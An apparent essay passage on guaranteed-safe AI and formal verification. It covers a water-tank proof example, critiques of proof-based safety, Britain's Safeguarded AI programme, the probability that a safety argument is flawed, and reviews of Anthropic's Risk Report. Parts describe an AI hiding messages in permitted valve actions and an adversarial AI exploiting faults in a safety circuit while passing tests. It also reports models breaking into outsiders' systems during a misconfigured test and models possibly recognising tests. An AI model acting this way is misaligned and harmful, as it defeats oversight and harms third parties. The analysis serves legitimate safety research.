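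### A tank that must not overflow

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. The paper has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro. It defines a *guaranteed safe* AI as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which of those effects are acceptable.
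- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that lets water into an open tank 4 metres deep. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 400 cm. The world model makes four claims:

1. While the valve is even partly open, the level rises by at most 3 cm per second.
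2. While the valve is closed, the level doesn't rise.
3. The valve closes within 10 seconds of receiving a signal to close, and stays closed while the signal lasts.
4. A sensor measures the level once a second, with an error of at most 5 cm.

The AI can control the valve freely as long as the latest reading is below 360 cm. At 360 cm or more, a simple circuit signals the valve to close and ignores the AI's commands until a reading is below 360 cm again. The first reading must also be below 360 cm.

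The tank can't overflow. At the last reading below 360 before any given moment, the true level was below 365. The next reading came a second later and made the circuit send its signal, and the valve was closed within 10 more seconds. The level rose by at most 33 cm in those 11 seconds, so it stayed below 398.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, because the worst it can do is keep the valve open. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, describes a general version of this design in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the system for as long as a simpler backup could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to check that this remains possible over the next few steps.

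The world model only limits how fast the water level can rise and doesn't predict the level itself, so the proof holds whether the rate is 1 cm per second or 2.9. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the valve sticks open at most once in 10,000 closings. Then the chance that it sticks at least once in 100 closings is at most 1%. With a second valve of the same quality on the same pipe, the chance that both stick on a given closing is at most 1 in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent. Identical parts can fail for the same reason, as Ariane 5's two identical units did, a twentieth of a second apart.

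The certificate does not cover heavy rain, which can raise the level while the valve is closed. It also doesn't cover a sensor that jams at 300 cm or a worker who puts a hose in the tank. In each case the proof is still valid, but the world model is false. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier can't check whether it does. The specification also has a gap, because it covers only the tank, and closing the valve might send the water back up the pipe and flood a house.

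In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. For the tank, moving the problem is useful because anyone who reads the second claim can ask about rain, a question that studying the AI's weights would not prompt. It is less clear that this would help if the world model had to describe a city.

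Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. If the readings rise while the valve is closed, the monitor can open an emergency drain. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor helps to check. But this monitor would not detect the jammed sensor, because it relies on that sensor's readings.

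### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will soon get strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. His main reason is that proofs are about symbols, and people have no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain design errors in the landing computer. This proved nothing about the descent, or even about whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

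Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete rules for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have built reliable models on top of them. As an example, he said that people cross millions of bridges every day without incident. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

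Nobody can use the basic laws of physics to calculate what a storm or a crowd will do, so bridge engineers work with simplified models, measured quantities and wide safety margins. Their rules are also written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. One of Dickson's readers pointed out that someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still succeed, by exploiting whatever the rules leave out. This is a serious problem for a programme meant to restrain hostile AI. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary and considers this a reason to do more proofs, but proving that a design follows the rules will not reveal what the rules omit.

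Another exchange was about the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A reader asked how anyone would prove that a ship won't lose power. A proof from basic physics would be impossibly complicated, while one from a circuit diagram would be trivial, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but can limit their probability and the damage they do. To calculate that probability, engineers need failure rates for the parts, which they have to get from tests and experience.

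Biology is even harder to predict. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro and Ammann reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need this much detail. Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve a list of DNA sequences, and would prove only that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much more realistic, but it is a smaller claim than the 2023 paper's claim of designs that are "provably safe for humans". The proof covers only the machine, so the board still has to judge which sequences are safe.

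Ammann suggests comparing each protein a virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an overapproximation. However, it would miss another danger Dickson had mentioned, harmful DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, because that DNA doesn't have to get past the surface proteins by itself.

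Dickson next objects that nobody has enough data about the starting conditions. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model that uses ranges instead of exact values doesn't need complete data. The proof for the tank, for example, needs only a first reading below 360.

This works when uncertainty stays small, but in a chaotic system uncertainty grows quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every day, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 days, and any sound prediction is then too vague to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit. The approach suits well-understood, non-chaotic systems, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do.

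The size of the proofs is also a concern. A chip designer commenting on Dickson's article pointed out that verifying a single division circuit had taken 7.5 hours of computation, and that engineers still rely on simulation for whole chips. A defender replied that people need to prove each part only once and can then use the result in larger proofs. That works only if each proof establishes what the next one assumes, and the two proofs about WPA2 left such a gap.

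Omohundro expected AI to make large proofs routine, and events have largely supported him. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is 17 million lines long. Dickson had already agreed that AI would probably help with proving, but he thought the main difficulty was writing the world models and specifications, and the ability to produce long proofs doesn't remove that difficulty. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read, but a world model of a city would be long, and people would have to check every claim in it against the city. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will draft these models and look for surprising consequences, while people remain able to audit the result.

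Dickson's last objection concerns hardware. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesis machine is correct, a buyer can't easily check that the machine they received matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot that runs on another person's computer can't inspect the machine at all.

The defenders propose giving each device a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity, with sensors that would erase the key if anyone tampered with the device. This makes it harder to substitute another machine. But a key does not show that the chip was made correctly, and Ammann concedes that people also need grounds to trust the hardware. Omohundro himself mentions *Rowhammer*, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The program never writes to those neighbouring cells, so a proof that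 assumes memory stores bits perfectly would not cover the attack.

### Resisting attack and doing no harm

In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That is a much easier goal than proving that an AI will do no harm.

People can prove that a program resists attack through its network connection without knowing who the attackers are or how clever they are. They can show that no sequence of messages makes the program reveal its key or open the tank's valve at the wrong time. The specification concerns only the program's own behaviour, and the world model can allow any message.

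Such a specification can still be too weak. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also say that, for 15 years, the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was 00000000. A launch system with that code could have met the specification.

Proving that a program will not harm anything else requires knowing how everything else can break. A reader of Dickson's article gave the example of an old database server on the internet with an undiscovered fault that a series of ordinary requests might trigger. To prove that a program will never send such a series, someone would have to know about the fault or forbid the program to contact other computers.

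If every other computer were proved to resist all messages, this problem would mostly disappear. That is a good argument for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rebuild infrastructure with proofs, but the plan works only for things people can rebuild. Nobody can redesign the human body to resist every virus, or the human mind to resist every persuasive message. Omohundro acknowledges that an AI might hide outside the protected infrastructure, and he considers the years before that infrastructure is finished to be the most dangerous.

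An approved action can also carry a hidden message. The AI in charge of the tank could signal to an accomplice by opening and closing the valve in Morse code, without ever breaking the 400 cm limit. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is correct, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This would suit a calculation with one right answer better than a tank, which can be run safely in many ways. Ammann also suggests a looser rule that limits how much information the AI's choice can contain.

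### A test that was connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic ran tests of how well its Claude models could break into computer systems, wrongly assuming that the tests were isolated. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In four incidents, models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

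The safety argument for such a test, written down or not, has the form Jackson and Zave described. The requirement is that the test harms no outsider, and the environment assumption is that nothing in the test can reach an outsider's computer. If the assumption is true, the requirement holds whatever the model does, so testers can let the model attack freely. The gatekeeper who tries out an unknown program in a sandbox relies on the same assumption.

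A proof about the intended design would not have revealed the error, which was in how people had set up the system. Supporters of verification could reasonably say that someone should have verified the isolation, since isolation is much easier to specify than harm. But someone also has to check the actual machines, for example by trying to reach an outside address before every test.

### Britain's programme

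Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public project that names guaranteed safety as its origin. It grew out of a research agenda, Mathematics for Safe AI, in which Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA at first described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In 2025 ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for this, according to its *Funding opportunities*.

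ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. In the revised plan, the part of the programme that was to develop the machine learning focuses on applications, including software verification, hardware security and the control of physical systems. In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. It said that the original remit continued in full and that the move affected no active funding.

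The new emphasis favours software, where Dickson's objections are weakest because the rules are known exactly and people can rebuild the parts that fail. It also allows a more direct test than the debate has had so far. Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, and a defender replied that less than a year had passed since the paper was published. From May to July 2026, ARIA invited applications for teams to build computer defences verified with the help of AI, and for another team to attack those defences with AI tools. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each defending team and £2 million to £3 million for the attackers.

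## How much confidence should a proof or a test record give?

The proof shows that the water tank can't overflow if the four claims about the valve, the water and the sensor are true. A person who lives downhill would probably rather know how likely an overflow is. The proof doesn't give that probability, because it assumes the four claims are true and, like any argument, can't account for the chance that it contains a mistake.

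Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offered a way to allow for them. They were writing about scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, for instance, one in a billion. Such a report really gives the chance of catastrophe *provided that its argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

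where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the sum is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the risk in the report. Here are some variations:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
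| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| None (proved impossible) | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |

Once the claimed risk is this low, lowering it further barely changes the total risk. The total falls only if people make a flaw less likely or less harmful.

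Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it would create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Suppose there was a one in a billion chance that the physicists' argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was. The risk from a flawed argument alone would be 10^−18, which is negligible but vastly larger than 10^−40. So 10^−40 may be a correct result of the calculation, but it isn't a reasonable estimate of the risk.

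Ord and colleagues argue that when a claimed risk is close to zero, uncertainty about the argument for it points to a higher risk rather than a lower one, because practically any other value is higher. They add that a second argument can help, since it may be sound even if the first is flawed. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments about the same system often share assumptions, and then one mistake can undermine both.

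### How often are proofs wrong?

The figure of 0.1% is a guess, and Ord and colleagues looked for evidence about what it should be. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested a rate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers stay in print. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug in roughly 1–2% of cases, although such mistakes can kill. This evidence suggests that 0.1% is not a pessimistic figure for an ordinary scientific argument, though none of it is about proofs.

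*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* acknowledges that the evidence for mathematics is little more than anecdote. It repeats a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When publishers prepared the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the mistakes, which took her three years. By one account, she could repair every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for a late one that claimed to prove a famous conjecture.

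If these stories are typical, P(not A) is high for published proofs, but the theorem is usually true even when its proof is wrong. Mathematicians seem to be good at guessing what is true before they can prove it. Expecting the same of safety proofs would be risky. Bentley's binary search gave correct answers on almost every array anyone tried, despite the gap in its proof. But an attacker looks for the exceptions, and once cryptographers found the gap in the proof about OCB2, they could forge messages.

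Machine checking removes most of the mistakes that Boas had in mind. To see how much this helps, it is useful to divide up the ways an argument can fail, as Ord and colleagues do. The background theory has to be adequate (T), the model of the particular situation has to be adequate (M), and the calculations have to be correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For a proof about software, the model includes the formal specification and the environment assumptions, and the calculations include the steps of the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 99.9%, 98% and 95%. The chance of a flaw is then about 7%. If a proof checker raises the probability for the calculations from 95% to 99.99%, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%, and nearly all of the remaining chance comes from the model. In the searches for bugs in verified software, most of the errors were also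 outside the checked proofs.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, took much the same view in the 2013 MIRI article on provable security. He argued that no system can be "provably secure" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the specification captures everything they care about or that the proof has no errors. The same applies to proofs that an AI is "friendly", meaning roughly that its goals are good for people. He expected friendliness to be much harder to specify, because doing so requires a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He still thought proofs were worth having because, other things being equal, they give more confidence than people could otherwise have.

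MIRI's slogan was that a friendly AI might work if people proved it correct and "definitely won't work" if they didn't. The first half fits the formula well, but the second would require the risk without a proof to be 100%, and the article gives no argument for that. The size of the possible harm may make it reasonable to refuse to run such a system without a proof, even if the harm isn't certain.

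### How long would a test have to run?

You can also estimate a program's risk by running it and counting the failures. If a program fails at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). When λ is 3/*n*, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. Any higher failure rate would make *n* hours without a failure less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate after such a run.

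After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per 1,000 hours. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely rare, and engineers commonly aim for less than one per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, the software would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies side by side would reduce this to about 340 years.

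In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that measuring the reliability of such software would take too much testing to be feasible. They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to record how the failure rate drops as engineers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail on one input in 30,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only about one input in a billion.

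Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take about as much testing as engineers were trying to avoid.

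The 95% bound is also easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. To get a probability, people have to say what they believed about the rate before the test. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (also 1993), does this. It shows that if someone starts with no particular view about the failure rate and then sees *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Anyone much more confident than that needs other evidence, such as a proof or knowledge of how the engineers worked. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence with tests could support stronger claims, but not a claim of only one failure per billion hours for complex software.

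All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. The nine-year record of Java's binary search was a good reason to trust it on small arrays, but no reason to trust it on an array of a billion entries.

### A tested component and a possibly perfect one

A proof and a test record can support a much stronger claim together than either could alone. Littlewood and John Rushby showed this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) for a system that fails only if both of its components fail. One component is complex, and testing has shown roughly how often it fails. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may well be perfect, meaning that no fault in its design will ever make it fail.

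The water tank is an example. Suppose tests show that the AI would let the tank overflow on one filling in 10,000 if nothing stopped it. The circuit that closes the valve has a proof, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that its design is faulty all the same. Then the chance of an overflow on any filling is at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This multiplication would not be safe with two ordinary failure rates, since a filling that is difficult for the AI might be difficult for the circuit too. But the 1% is the chance that the circuit has any fault at all. It either has one or hasn't, whichever filling comes next, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The result is also cautious, because it assumes that a faulty circuit fails every time the AI does. (Broken valves and other worn parts need a separate estimate.)

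Engineers don't know either number exactly, and the same mistake could make both too low. For instance, if they misunderstood how the tank fills, they may have tested the AI under the wrong conditions and proved the wrong thing about the circuit. Littlewood and Rushby add a term to the bound for such shared mistakes. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000, the bound rises from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million.

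The calculation could also fail if the tested component were an AI whose goal was to make the tank overflow. Such an AI might study the circuit and misbehave only if it found a fault. It would then pass every test with a sound circuit, and those results would be no evidence of what it would do with a faulty one.

### An AI developer's safety argument

AI developers have no proof that their most capable models are safe, so they base their case for safety on tests, experience and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The last claim resembles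 the requirement that a world model include every effect that matters.

Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence against unnoticed misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. If these were independent, they would be much stronger together than any one alone. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would make the test results weaker evidence, and perhaps the experience with earlier models too, since Anthropic presumably tested those models in similar ways.

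In February, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low". It raised this rating to "low" in August because its models had attacked outside systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

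Limited capabilities lower P(X | not A) in the formula, because even if Anthropic is wrong about its models' alignment, the models probably can't yet cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to think the present risk is low, but it gets weaker with each more capable model. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

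Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It can be reasonable to accept the conclusion that a risk is low while rejecting the method behind it, because a method that would miss a high risk gives little evidence of a low one. Suppose you start with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and a method always returns "low" when the risk is low. If it also returns "low" in 80% of the cases where the risk is high, that result should reduce your suspicion only to about 8%. If it makes that mistake in just 5% of those cases, your suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. Anthropic wrote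 in a November post on evaluations that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

A good record in use has similar limits. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. Taken alone, five weeks without an incident would give a 95% upper bound of 0.6 incidents a week, or about 30 a year. Counting conversations instead of weeks would give a tiny bound per conversation, but that calculation treats conversations as random trials. A model that misbehaved only when a particular opportunity arose would not fail at random.

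METR described the October review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it examined another part of the same report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for an early warning was a doubling of the pace of progress, and it had said that its models had not yet reached it. METR studied extensive non-public data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.
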